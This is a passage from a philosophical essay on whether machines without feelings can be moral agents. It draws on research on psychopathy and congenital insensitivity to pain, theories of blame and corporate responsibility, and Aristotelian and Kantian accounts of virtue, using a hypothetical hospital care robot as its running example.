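The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that separated the two questions Levy distinguishes. American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits read moral dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with more of these traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. Levy's anthropologist differs only in her own standards, so she may be an imperfect model of a psychopath. However, few online workers are psychopaths,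 so the results may not apply to psychopaths.

Other studies found differences in how psychopaths judge particular harms. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths were more willing than others to judge accidental harms permissible. They suggest that psychopaths fail to appreciate the victim's emotional experience of the harm. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits affected people's judgments about frightening someone more than their judgments about injuring someone. This difference may help explain why results conflict, since the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning alone, and rarely include questions about a victim's distress.

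Psychopaths may also differ from one another in ways that a single label hides. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, criminal offenders' total psychopathy scores had no meaningful connection with their moral decisions, but their scores on separate facets of psychopathy did, and not all in the same direction.

Blair's original claim has therefore not held up well. Many psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, although they may take some harms less seriously than other people. Philosophical arguments that assume psychopaths do not understand morality go beyond the evidence.

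### Blameless or merely bad?

Véliz agrees with a 2007 paper by Levy that psychopaths are not full moral agents. They can report what others think is right and wrong, but they do not respond to moral reasons as moral reasons, and it is not their fault that they are this way.

In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders even if they know what morality requires. He thinks blame should depend on what an agent intends and which considerations the agent is aware of. A man who sees that his victim's distress is a serious moral reason to stop but carries on anyway acts worse than one who never recognizes such a reason. According to Levy, the psychopath knows that he is causing distress but does not see it as a special kind of reason to stop.

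To support this, Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks its rules by failing to help catch an escaped slave. We would not blame him. To him, breaking a genuine moral rule is the same, because both are just rules that other people accept. Levy concludes that his ignorance excuses him in both cases.

But a simpler reason not to blame the psychopath who lets the slave go is that he has done nothing wrong. The two situations are also not quite the same from his point of view, because when he beats someone, he can hear the victim begging him to stop. Levy quotes a rapist who admits that his victims are frightened but says he does not really understand it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." This seems to support Véliz, since the man has apparently never felt fear as something bad. Yet his victims were showing him how bad it was for them, and it made no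 difference to him. Some philosophers think we should blame him for exactly this complete disregard for others.

Levy's other argument concerns the ability to imagine oneself in the past or the future, which psychologists call mental time travel. This ability lets people form long-term plans, and killing or injuring someone is especially wrong partly because it destroys or disrupts those plans. Levy thinks many psychopaths are so poor at mental time travel that they barely understand what it is to have such plans. One prisoner said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he was qualified for none of these. Another felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy argues that if these psychopaths do not see others as having plans, they cannot intend the special harm of ruining those plans.

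Levy admits that this excuse may not cover the successful psychopaths who pursue careers, and that the deficits probably come in degrees. This argument also depends less on feeling than the one about distress, because a man who cannot plan for next year has a problem with memory and imagination as well as emotion. The care robot, by contrast, might track a patient's plans very well and recognize that an overdose would end them.

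Semler thinks psychopaths might be bad moral agents. They may understand moral concepts and apply them correctly, but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to follow them. If psychopaths are not moral agents, a lack of empathy may not be the reason. Semler cites the legal scholar Paul Litton, who describes a wide range of deficits in psychopaths' ability to govern themselves rationally. Semler's first suggestion best fits the more capable psychopaths. A swindler who plans for months, hides the evidence and knows exactly how his victims will feel seems to be a moral agent who acts badly. Litton's explanation is more plausible for a man who cannot resist a passing impulse.

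### Intelligence without conscience

Véliz also uses psychopaths to answer what she calls the general intelligence objection. The objector agrees that algorithms are not moral agents, but thinks this is because they are not smart enough. A chess program cannot give up chess for philanthropy because chess is all it can do. On this view, a "masteralgorithm" with general intelligence would be a moral agent whether or not it could feel.

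Véliz replies that psychopaths have general intelligence, and some have a higher IQ than most people, yet they cannot appreciate morality. She also cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If so, the smartest robot we could build might not care at all about others' well-being.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees moral agency, but it does not show that moral agency also requires feeling. A robot with selfish goals might be a bad moral agent, as selfish people are. If intelligence can accompany any goal, it can accompany the goal of keeping patients alive for their own sake, and the orthogonality thesis does not imply that a machine would have to feel anything to pursue that goal. Véliz would say that the goal would not really be the machine's own, but she needs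 her premise about caring to support that claim, and the evidence about psychopaths does not help her.

Psychopaths are very unlike moral zombies. A psychopath has feelings but acts without remorse. The nurse's zombie twin has no feelings, but if she hurts a patient through carelessness, she apologizes, lies awake that night and checks the chart twice the next day. The psychopath lacks both the feeling of remorse and its usual effects. If he is not a moral agent, that could be because nothing in him has those effects, whereas something in the zombie does.

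### Two kinds of empathy

According to Semler, Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate about morality and make moral judgments, so moral agency does not require empathy.

Elisa Aaltola answered in 2014 by distinguishing two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to represent what another person is feeling, and affective empathy is the ability to share some of that feeling. A nurse who can tell from a patient's voice that he is afraid has cognitive empathy. If his fear also makes her uneasy, she has affective empathy as well. Aaltola relied on the psychologist Adam Smith's view, set out in two papers from 2006 and 2009, that autistic people have high affective but low cognitive empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse. Since autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths, on this view, are not, Aaltola concluded that moral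 agency requires affective empathy.

Kennett and Aaltola give conflicting descriptions of autistic people. If autistic people readily share others' feelings, as Aaltola thinks, they are not an example of moral agency without empathy. If they do not, Aaltola's contrast between them and psychopaths fails. Both also generalize about a very varied group. One autistic woman may misread a colleague's expression but be deeply upset once she learns that he is in trouble, while another may understand his trouble perfectly and feel little. We can be much more confident that autistic adults are moral agents than about which kind of empathy makes them so.

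The claim about psychopaths is doubtful too. According to *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy*, people with strong psychopathic traits typically have trouble recognizing other people's emotions, including distress and pain. If so, their cognitive empathy is also impaired, and comparing them with autistic people cannot show which kind of empathy matters.

Semler objects that Aaltola's conclusion would not follow even if the descriptions were right, because psychopaths may be bad moral agents or may have other relevant deficits. She imagines an agent with only cognitive empathy, which represents other people's feelings accurately and reasons about them. She thinks this is all it needs to be a moral agent. That seems too quick, because people can use cognitive empathy to hurt as well as to help. A torturer, for example, needs to know what his victim feels. Semler's agent would also have to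 want people to be well, which she thinks is possible without feeling.

Véliz can accept Kennett's conclusion without giving up the sentience requirement. An autistic person who had no empathy of either kind would still know pain and pleasure from experience. The conclusion would count only against Véliz's further suggestion that moral agents may need emotions such as compassion.

### Does a high pain threshold make people callous?

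Véliz suggests that psychopaths may have trouble with morality because they are less sentient than other people. She cites a 2016 study by Brislin and colleagues, which linked psychopathic traits to a higher tolerance for pain. Psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, and Véliz infers that not minding one's own pain may contribute to not minding other people's.

More recent work gives this idea some support. *Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy* notes that the trait of meanness goes with a higher tolerance for pain and less empathy for others in pain. *Own Pain Distress Mediates the Link Between the Lifestyle Facet of Psychopathy* comes closest to testing Véliz's explanation. People with more psychopathic traits found their own pain less distressing, which helped explain why some of them gave lower estimates of how much pain would distress others.

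But the link with low estimates held only for the lifestyle facet, which covers traits such as impulsiveness and irresponsibility. The affective facet, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, was not significantly related to people's estimates of others' distress. People who scored higher on it judged fewer actions permissible in a set of moral dilemmas, which surprised the researchers. These are also correlations, so they don't show whether being less sensitive to pain makes people callous or something else causes both.

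If insensitivity to pain did make people callous, those who feel no pain at all should be the most callous of all.

### People who have never felt pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare condition in which a person grows up almost entirely without the pain that injuries normally cause. The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how people with the condition judge the pain of others. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), they compared patients with healthy people on several tasks:

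| What they judged | How the patients compared with healthy people |
|---|---|
| Painful situations described in words | They knew as much about other people's pain |
| Faces showing pain | They were about equally ready to infer pain |
| Video clips of painful events, with no visible or audible reaction from the victim | They gave lower and more variable ratings, and had weaker aversive reactions |

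The patients' ratings of others' pain varied a good deal, and those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings. Empathy made no such difference among the healthy people. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people can perceive others' pain, and feel empathy for it, without experiencing pain normally themselves. But people who have never felt pain may greatly underestimate a victim's pain when the victim shows no emotion, unless they have enough empathy to compensate.

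This is evidence against a strong reading of Véliz's premise. The patients had learned from other people which situations hurt, and knew this as well as people who had felt pain themselves. The care robot might make mistakes similar to theirs. It could learn that a broken rib is painful and recognize a grimace, but it might underestimate the pain of a man who lies still and does not complain. A hospital could reduce the problem by having the robot ask him how much pain he is in.

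The study did not test moral judgment, however. Someone who underestimates how much a burn hurts may still know that it is wrong to burn people. It is also possible to estimate pain accurately without seeing anything wrong with causing it.

### What the brain scans add

Some scientists think we understand other people's pain by simulating it with the brain's own pain system. If so, people who have never felt pain should respond differently when they see someone else get hurt. In 2009 Danziger and colleagues scanned 13 such patients and 13 healthy people while they looked at injuries and at faces in pain. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that these sights activated two areas associated with pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, in both groups.

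Danziger's team suggested that these areas may respond to the emotional importance of what a person sees rather than simulate the pain itself. The same areas are active when people grieve or feel socially excluded. Among the patients, but not the healthy people, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in areas along the middle of the brain that help people take another's perspective. Danziger told Science News in *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine* that empathy is "far from automatic" for these patients. The patients may be relating the injuries they see to their own emotional pain.

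Ordinary people may rely more on their own sense of pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* found that when hypnosis dulled people's own pain, their brains also responded less to the pain of others. The patients, who have lacked pain since birth, may have developed another way of reaching the same understanding. That would fit Sliwa's view that people can learn right from wrong in different ways. But the patients' way seems to depend on emotion, which the care robot would lack.

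### Kim

A more extreme case suggests that much feeling can remain when bodily sensation is missing. *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-year-old woman, Kim, who has never been able to feel touch, temperature or pain on the surface of her body. At school she once held a pizza pan straight from the oven and didn't realize it had burned her until she saw the blisters hours later. She has a law degree and works in legal research. She has kept friends from high school and college, and recognizes emotions in herself and others. Mason and colleagues did not test her moral judgment, but nothing in their description suggests that she is callous.

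Kim's description of her emotions does not include the racing heart that Véliz considers part of how people feel, although Kim says her muscles tighten when she is anxious. She says anger is like "a war in [her] head". So some of the bodily sensations Véliz mentions are probably not necessary for emotion, though Kim's case does not show that someone could have emotions without a body.

Another detail favors Véliz. Kim has almost no sense of taste, and at 35 she said she did not know what words such as "sweet" and "salty" meant, although her vocabulary is exceptionally good. Evidently even a clever person who often hears a word may not feel that she understands it if she lacks the experience it describes. But few people would have needed Kim to know how salt tastes. Pain matters much more to how we treat one another, and Danziger's patients had learned enough about it to match healthy people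 when the researchers described situations in words.

### The person nobody can study

Véliz can accept all these findings because everyone in the studies can feel something. A person who cannot feel a burn, for example, may still feel grief. The findings therefore cannot show whether a being with no feelings at all could be a moral agent.

The studies are more informative about how people become moral than about what moral agency requires. They suggest that physical pain matters less than one might expect, and that some emotional involvement with other people matters more. But an emotion could be important in human development without being part of moral agency itself. Similarly, most children learn language by hearing it, but language does not require hearing, since deaf children learn to sign.

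Studying more suitable patients could not settle the question either. When people lose a feeling, they usually also lose some of what it does for them, so it is hard to tell which loss explains a change in their behavior. As far as anyone knows, a human being who felt nothing at all would be unconscious, so studying one would teach us nothing about a robot that can act without feeling, such as one that checks medicines on a hospital ward.

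## Blame, punishment and the case of corporations

Everyone in those studies could feel something, but people also blame things that seem to have no feelings. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and led to the largest oil spill in history. The oil company BP pleaded guilty to several counts of manslaughter and agreed to pay $4.5 billion in fines. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that everyone in New Orleans was angry with BP but had trouble finding anything to be angry at. Some people boycotted BP gas stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that owned them.

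If BP is a moral agent in the strict sense and feels nothing, the sentience requirement is false. But a guilty plea does not show that BP is such an agent. Shoemaker points out that criminal responsibility is quite different from the responsibility people assign to one another in everyday life, and he thinks everyday responsibility itself comes in several kinds.

### Three kinds of responsibility

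Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability in 1996, and Shoemaker argued in 2011 that answerability is different from both. Suppose a nurse notices that a morphine order looks far too high but gives the dose anyway, because her shift is about to end. Her colleagues might say any of the following:

| Kind of responsibility | What they say about the nurse | What must be true of her |
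|---|---|---|
| Attributability | What she did shows how careless she is | She has lasting traits or values that her conduct expresses |
| Answerability | She owes the family an explanation | She acted for reasons that she can give, defend and reconsider |
| Accountability | She deserves the family's anger, and perhaps punishment | She is a fair target of anger or punishment |

"Accountability" here means much more than being the source of some harm, which is all Floridi and Sanders mean by it.

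People can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. A doctor who follows a sensible guideline and whose patient dies owes the family an explanation but does not deserve their anger. Someone who accepts Levy's view of psychopaths can call a psychopath cruel and still think he deserves less blame than other offenders.

Answerability seems to be the kind of responsibility that least requires feeling. To answer for the dose, the nurse has to say why she gave it, listen to objections and perhaps admit that her reason was a bad one. Her zombie twin can do all of this. Véliz would reply that answering to others includes recognizing their claims, and that nobody can do that without a sense of what it feels like to be harmed. But this repeats her premise about harm without giving any new reason to accept it.

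Attributability is less clear. The twin would cut the same corners as the nurse for the rest of her career, so calling her careless is as useful as calling the nurse careless. Kindness is harder to attribute to her, because if a kind person is one who cares about others, and caring is an emotion, the twin can only behave as a kind person would.

The best case for the sentience requirement concerns accountability, because anger and punishment seem to be aimed at someone who can mind them.

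### Resentment as a demand

In a 1962 lecture, *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the feelings people have when others treat them badly. If someone steps on my hand, he observed, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. Resentment is a response to ill will or indifference toward oneself, indignation is a response to ill will toward other people, and guilt is a response to one's own ill will. Strawson called these feelings reactive attitudes, and he thought that holding people responsible consists largely in being prone to them.

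He also described how people give them up. If the man slipped, we stop resenting what he did but still regard him as someone we could resent. If the person responsible is a small child or is having delusions, we stop seeing them that way, at least for a time, and think instead about how to manage, treat or train them.

Michael McKenna comes closer to concluding that a responsible agent must be able to feel. He compares blame to conversation. As Shoemaker reports the argument, when we resent a wrongdoer we are telling him that he owes others goodwill, which makes sense only if he can understand the message and respond, for example with guilt. McKenna thinks that a being can understand others' resentment only if it can resent others itself. If he is right, it makes no sense to blame a being that cannot feel.

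But blame does not always need a listener. People blame the dead and colleagues who have left the room. Some philosophers hold that blame is basically protest. A slave who angrily blames his owner stands up for himself, and the blame is apt even if it merely amuses the owner. Shoemaker replies that blame must involve more than protest, because people also protest without blaming anyone. When Sister Helen Prejean holds a candlelight vigil outside a prison before an execution, she draws attention to a practice she thinks is wrong, and the vigil is powerful partly because she blames nobody. The slave owner is also an ordinary man who refuses to listen, so his case shows that blame can be apt when an offender won't respond to it, but not when the offender can't.

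The nurse's zombie twin causes a different problem for McKenna's argument. If a patient's daughter tells the twin she resents her, the twin understands, apologizes, and changes how she works. She would also protest if someone treated her unfairly. Someone who thinks that responsibility depends only on our practices has no reason to exclude her, because she fits into those practices perfectly. To exclude her, they would have to add that she must feel what she expresses. This requirement is an addition to Strawson's account and needs its own defense, although perhaps people do assume it of one another and would be shaken to learn that a colleague didn't meet it.

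### Punishing what cannot suffer

Locking a robot in a cell might put on an interesting show, Véliz says, but it "would be mere staging", because the loss of freedom punishes only a being that values freedom. One can turn this remark into an argument for the sentience requirement:

1. To punish someone is to impose something that is bad for them because they did wrong.
2. Nothing is bad for a being that cannot suffer.
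3. So nobody can punish a being that cannot suffer.
4. If nobody can punish a being for doing wrong, it is not a moral agent.
5. Therefore, a being that cannot suffer is not a moral agent.

Punishment doesn't have to cause suffering, but it does have to take away something of value. A fraudster who is about to retire may not mind if a court bans him from running a company. The ban still punishes him, though not very effectively. It is therefore not obvious that nothing is bad for a being that cannot suffer. Whether an unfeeling being can have anything of value to lose depends on the dispute about valuing, which the argument from punishment does not settle.

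The claim that a moral agent must be punishable is also open to doubt. Suppose a woman has followed the Stoics so successfully that no loss or pain troubles her any more, so prison wouldn't trouble her either. If she poisons a neighbor to get his land, she has clearly done wrong and owes his family an answer. She was once able to suffer, so she isn't a perfect counterexample, but it is hard to see why that should matter. Punishment seems to be one of the ways communities respond to wrongdoing, along with demanding explanations and repairing the damage, and people would still do wrong in a community that gave it up.

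A better argument uses guilt instead of prison. Some philosophers think that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. If so, a being can be blameworthy only if it makes sense to say that it deserves this feeling. People can deserve things they are unable to receive, such as a prize for a novelist who dies before the judges meet. But the novelist was the kind of being that could have enjoyed a prize, while the care robot was never able to feel guilty. On this view, an unfeeling being could not be accountable, though it might still act for moral reasons and answer for what it did.

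Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, goes further and argues that an agent can be morally responsible without being able to appreciate its punishment. We usually blame people only if they chose to do something with moral consequences, were of sound mind, and can appreciate that it was wrong. Tollon wants to drop the last condition. He points out that courts send psychopaths to prison to protect everyone else, even though it is unclear that prison improves their behavior. Similarly, people could "punish" a machine by reprogramming it or turning it off.

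The comparison is not very convincing. Psychopaths may feel no guilt, but most of them want to stay out of prison. And if the purpose is only to protect others, locking up a psychopath is more like quarantine than punishment. People can turn off a machine, or censure a program in the ways Floridi and Sanders describe, even if it is not responsible for anything.

### A decision nobody made

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies can be agents, even though they are very unlike people. A group can reach decisions that none of its members would have made, so when we say that BP decided something, we may mean more than that some of its managers did.

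Suppose a company discovers a fault in one of its morphine pumps. Three directors have agreed to go on selling the pump only if the fault is rare, nurses would notice it in time, and a patient would survive it. They vote as follows:

| Director | Is the fault rare? | Would nurses notice? | Would a patient survive? | Keep selling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
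| Clara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on whether to keep selling, the company withdraws the pump while officially believing everything that favors selling it. If the votes on the three questions settle the matter, the company is consistent but makes a decision that every director opposes. Pettit thinks groups are under strong pressure to reason in the consistent way, because their past judgments constrain their present ones and nobody could rely on a group that contradicted itself over time. A group that reasons like this has judgments and intentions that are not simply those of its members. It can also explain itself to others and change course when they give it good reasons, which is what Pettit thinks freedom and responsibility require.

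A critic of Véliz can use such groups as a counterexample. We understand what a group does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, just as we explain why a dog waits by the door at four o'clock by supposing that the dog, not some part of its brain, wants a walk. Likewise, a philosophy department may want to attract good researchers, though there is nothing it is like to be the department. If a university or a state can act for reasons, some of those reasons can be moral, and it can do wrong without feeling anything.

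This argument makes acting for moral reasons too easy if it requires only that an observer can make sense of the behavior in moral terms. The robot that helps shoppers in order to show them an advertisement also behaves as a kind person would. The pump company is a better example, because it has a procedure for weighing considerations, and one can check whether those considerations affected the result. But it does not clearly show that the company did wrong and the directors did not. Each director could see the combined result of the votes and could have refused to accept it. The example works better if the engineers vote on one question and the doctors on another, and nobody sees the combined result until the pumps have shipped.

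### Whose guilt?

A defender of the sentience requirement can also say that companies are not really unfeeling, because their members can feel, and that may be all the feeling a company needs. If the pump kills someone, an employee reads the family's letter and is horrified, and a director who is ashamed to face the family insists on a recall.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, think that a moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation, and that a company needs these attitudes for itself, just as it needs its own beliefs and intentions. But they think a company can have something morally equivalent to them. A guilty person believes she did wrong, keeps her attention on it, wants to make amends and behave differently, and thinks this response is fitting. The pump company can record in its minutes that it was wrong to go on selling, return to the case at every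 meeting, compensate the family and change its voting rule. On this view, the pain of guilt matters only because it helps people notice what they did and moves them to do something about it, and a company can do both without feeling pain.

Shoemaker replies that this leaves out what victims want, and he asks what makes people stop being angry. If a friend breaks a promise to help you move house, he might admit it, apologize, or offer to pay for a van. But the best predictor of forgiveness is sincere remorse, and if you learned he had only pretended to be sorry, you would probably take back your forgiveness. Shoemaker describes remorse as the pain of seeing what you did from the other person's point of view. A company can apologize and pay, but it cannot feel that pain. If angry blame is a demand for remorse, there is no point in directing it at a company.

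This explains fairly well why anger at BP could not be satisfied. It is less decisive against the nurse's zombie twin, who repeatedly goes over her mistake and pictures the ward as it looked from the patient's bed. Shoemaker values remorse partly because it is hard to fake, and so shows that the wrongdoer is committed to the values that others share. The twin's state shows this just as reliably. We distrust a friend who fakes remorse because he will probably let us down again, but the twin is no more likely than the nurse to repeat her mistake. The remaining objection is that the patient wants her to *feel* what she did. He might want this badly enough to refuse to forgive her on learning that she cannot. But he would then be refusing to forgive her for wronging him, so it would be odd to conclude that she had not wronged him.

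Shoemaker thinks BP seems both responsible and not responsible only because people assume there is one kind of responsibility. If there are several, a company can be responsible in a way that does not make it an appropriate target of anger, and the same could be true of a machine.

### When nobody works there

Suppose the pump company replaces its employees one at a time with programs, until no people work there. It still weighs evidence about faults, issues apologies and compensates families. If List and Pettit are right that its organization makes it an agent, it should still be an agent, since its organization has not changed.

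Yet the company may have lost its access to moral reasons. Björnsson and Hess argue that companies have this access because their members do and can bring those reasons into the company's deliberations. The employee who was horrified by the letter might have noticed a kind of harm that no procedure mentioned. We cannot learn from companies with human employees whether a program could notice it too, which is the old question about machines and moral reasons. These companies show at most that something can be a moral agent without having feelings *of its own* if it is made up of beings that feel.

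Fines also deter companies in large part because people dislike losing money, as BP's managers and shareholders did when the company was fined $4.5 billion. If the automated company had no owners, nobody would mind losing the money. Its programs might still change their behavior to avoid another fine, much as a mail filter changes after a correction. That would be a good reason to fine the company, but the fine would work more like a price than a punishment.

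### Do the makers escape?

Véliz warns that calling an algorithm a moral agent could let its makers escape blame and become reckless. She sees no benefit that would offset this danger, because the label neither helps people understand the algorithm nor makes anyone answer for the harm it causes.

Loose language adds to the danger. IVADO (2026), a Montreal AI research consortium, observes that computer scientists often call systems "agents" without implying moral responsibility, while philosophers usually use the word for members of a moral community. People then confuse the two senses and talk about a system's "choices" or even its "intentions".

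Tollon discusses an accident that shows why it matters to look for the people involved. In 2006 a driverless magnetic levitation train in Germany hit a maintenance truck, and 23 people died. Passengers could see the truck ahead but had no driver to warn. The main cause was apparently human error, because staff had not followed the regulations, though it would have been easy to blame the automatic system. Tollon expects that as machines become more independent, in some cases a machine will be responsible and no human will be. Véliz thinks people will reach this kind of verdict too readily.

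But as with the general and his soldiers, blaming one party does not have to reduce the blame another deserves. If a care robot were a moral agent, its maker could still be to blame for selling it untested. Corporate law offers some evidence for both sides. Treating a company as a separate person shields some of the people behind it, since limited liability usually protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, however much harm the company does. But a court can still convict an executive who committed a crime.

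Semler also accepts that unfeeling machines could be moral agents without excusing the people who use them. In her thesis she argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to existing AI systems, even if their answers are accurate, because this replaces moral actions with mere behavior. The person who delegates is then at fault for doing so.

Belief in moral machines could be true even if it did make engineers reckless, just as a driver's brakes may be good even if his trust in them makes him drive faster. Whether the care robot withheld the dose for a moral reason does not depend on how engineers would react to the answer. Véliz treats moral agency as a practical question, which does make sense when deciding whom to punish, because a community can ask what good a punishment would do.

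### Must a moral agent be a moral patient?

Blame and punishment usually affect whoever receives them, which may be one reason people expect a moral agent to be a moral patient as well. In 2008, the philosopher Steve Torrance discussed a strong version of this idea, called the organic view. On this view, only organisms can be sentient, and only sentient beings can be proper subjects of moral concern or moral appraisal. A laboratory-made organism could qualify, but a mere machine could not. Tollon reports that Torrance was sympathetic to the view without fully endorsing it.

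Torrance supported the view by arguing that moral decisions require "empathic rationality", in which an agent identifies with what others are going through. A machine might work out that an action would hurt someone, but it would not truly understand the hurt unless it could have such experiences itself. He also argued that organisms maintain themselves and have an inherent drive to survive, whereas a machine does not care what happens to it and depends on its makers to keep it running.

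Tollon objects that plants and single-celled organisms also maintain themselves, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. Torrance also does not explain why feeling could arise only from self-maintenance and not from programming. These are good objections to the claim that only organisms can feel. Tollon also objects that nobody can check who is sentient and that people guess badly. For example, they underrate fish because fish lack facial expressions we recognize. As with Himma's requirement, this makes the view hard to apply but does not show that it is false.

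The argument from empathic rationality is close to Véliz's premise about harm, and the two succeed or fail together. If the argument succeeds, every moral agent is sentient and therefore a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues note that a moral agent without consciousness would break the link between moral agency and moral patiency, and Semler takes no position on how they are related.

A robot gardener in Torrance (2013), *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, shows that whether a robot suffers is a different question from whether it acts for moral reasons. The robot's owner mistreats it whenever its mowing or weeding is not good enough, and it shows convincing signs of distress. Torrance thinks there is a fact about whether it really suffers, whatever society comes to believe, and that this fact bears on whether the owner wrongs it. Now suppose the robot also refuses to spray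 a poison that would drift into a garden where children are playing. To learn whether it refused for a moral reason, we would want to know what it would do if the children went indoors or the wind changed, and finding out that it suffers would not tell us that.

Some philosophers connect agents and patients without relying on feeling in this way. Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, argues that the capacity for intentional action is necessary and sufficient for moral status, though he also thinks that whatever has this capacity is sentient. On his view, a care robot that could really act would also be able to feel. Delon, in *Agential value*, holds that all agents have a welfare and moral status, whether or not they are sentient. If so, the robot could have a welfare without feeling anything, and a hospital that erased its memory as a penalty might be punishing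 it after all.

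## What follows for virtue

Someone who praises a nurse for stopping an overdose may admire only what she did that evening. More often, people also admire the nurse herself, as a careful and kind person who would do the same tomorrow. They are then crediting her with virtues. If Véliz is right about moral agency, the care robot can never deserve this kind of admiration, however well it behaves:

1. Virtues are excellences of moral agents.
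2. Machines that feel nothing are not moral agents.
3. Therefore, machines that feel nothing have no virtues.

Véliz does not make this argument, but its second premise follows from her own. Even if that premise is false, the robot would have to be a good moral agent to be virtuous, since liars and thieves are moral agents too.

The premise that virtues are excellences of moral agents applies only to moral virtues, such as kindness, honesty and courage. In the broadest sense, any excellent disposition is a virtue. *Virtues for AI* (Ohlhorst, 2025) gives the example of the sharpness of a knife, which lets the knife cut well. The robot's accuracy with doses is a virtue in this sense.

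### Kindness without responsibility

In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at a zoo near Chicago. A gorilla named Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a door where the staff could reach him. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in 2012 that some animals sometimes act from moral motives, and he calls these animals moral subjects. Their motives are emotions, such as compassion for another creature in distress. But an animal cannot ask itself whether compassion is a good motive or whether it ought to resist it, so Rowlands does not hold the animal responsible for what it does or count it as a moral agent.

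If a gorilla is regularly compassionate in this way, her compassion looks like a moral excellence in a being that is not a moral agent. Aristotle would have called it a natural virtue. He thought children and animals can have good natural dispositions, but that without understanding these dispositions do harm, just as a strong man who cannot see may fall heavily. A compassionate gorilla might attack a nurse for making a child cry during a vaccination. Her compassion is good, but she cannot tell when it is misplaced, so one can reasonably deny that it is a virtue in the full sense.

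One could also save the premise by calling the gorilla a moral agent. Gudmunsen notes that some philosophers do not require moral agents to be responsible, but he keeps the requirement because the usual concept of moral agency includes it.

None of this shows that the care robot can be virtuous. Unlike the gorilla, who has a feeling that she cannot examine, the robot can examine reasons but has no feelings. Even if virtue does not require responsibility, Véliz can say that it requires a moral motive, which she thinks an unfeeling being cannot have.

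### Glad to do the right thing

Even if Semler is right that an unfeeling robot can be a moral agent, it might still be unable to be virtuous. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person feels rightly as well as acting rightly. A generous man gives the right amount to the right people and is glad to give it. Someone who abstains from bodily pleasures is temperate if he enjoys abstaining, but not if he resents it. Aristotle also thought it a fault to feel too little, and said that a man who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or the waves, would be mad or insensible rather than brave.

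Aristotle contrasts the virtuous person with the continent person, who does the right thing despite wanting to do otherwise. For example, two nurses might stay late with a dying patient. One wants to be there, while the other longs to go home and stays only because she thinks she should. Both do the same thing for the patient, but Aristotle would call only the first virtuous.

The care robot fits neither description. It is not glad to be at the bedside, and it does not long to go home. Like a virtuous person, it acts without inner struggle, but only because it has no feelings that could conflict with its judgment. Aristotle thinks it would be vulgar to praise the gods for temperance, because they have no bad appetites, and it would be just as odd to praise the robot for temperance.

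Kant's account seems more promising for the robot, because he admired a man of cold temperament who helps others out of duty rather than sympathy. But that man still has selfish inclinations to overcome, and Kant described virtue as a kind of strength in overcoming inclinations that oppose duty. He thought that a being that could never be tempted would have no use for virtue.

The nurse's zombie twin is a harder case. One of her states functions exactly like a longing for home, and another exactly like a wish to stay. If virtue is harmony among a person's motives, the twin can be virtuous or continent, depending on whether these states conflict. An Aristotelian who wants to exclude her must say that felt pleasure is part of virtue. Aristotle gives some support to both sides. He calls the pleasure people take in their actions a sign of their character, which suggests that character is distinct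 from the pleasure and that the twin could perhaps have the same character. But he also says that virtue is concerned with pleasures and pains, so he did not regard them only as signs.

### The case against virtuous robots

Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argued in 2022 that robots can behave as virtuous people do but cannot be virtuous. Following Aristotle, they hold that virtue requires doing the right actions with the right feelings and in the right way. Robots immediately fail the requirement about feelings. Since a critic might call that requirement too human-centered, they argue that robots could not be virtuous even without it.

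They imagine a child in the path of a vehicle. A man might push the child to safety, a rolling stone might do so by chance, or a robot might do so because its makers gave it the general goal of protecting children. They accept that the robot resembles the man more than the stone, and even that machines might soon act with knowledge and choose good actions for their own sake. But they deny that a machine can have a firm character, act for the right reasons or have practical wisdom, the judgment about particular situations that people acquire by living a life.

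Constantinescu and Crisp deny that machines can act for the right reasons, but this fits poorly with what they have already allowed. If a robot chooses to save a child for the sake of saving the child, it is hard to see what better reason it could have. They answer that virtuous people experience their reasons, which have become part of how they see a situation. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* also treats experience as a precondition of acting for the right reasons. But this brings back the requirement about feelings, or at least consciousness, that Constantinescu and Crisp had set aside.

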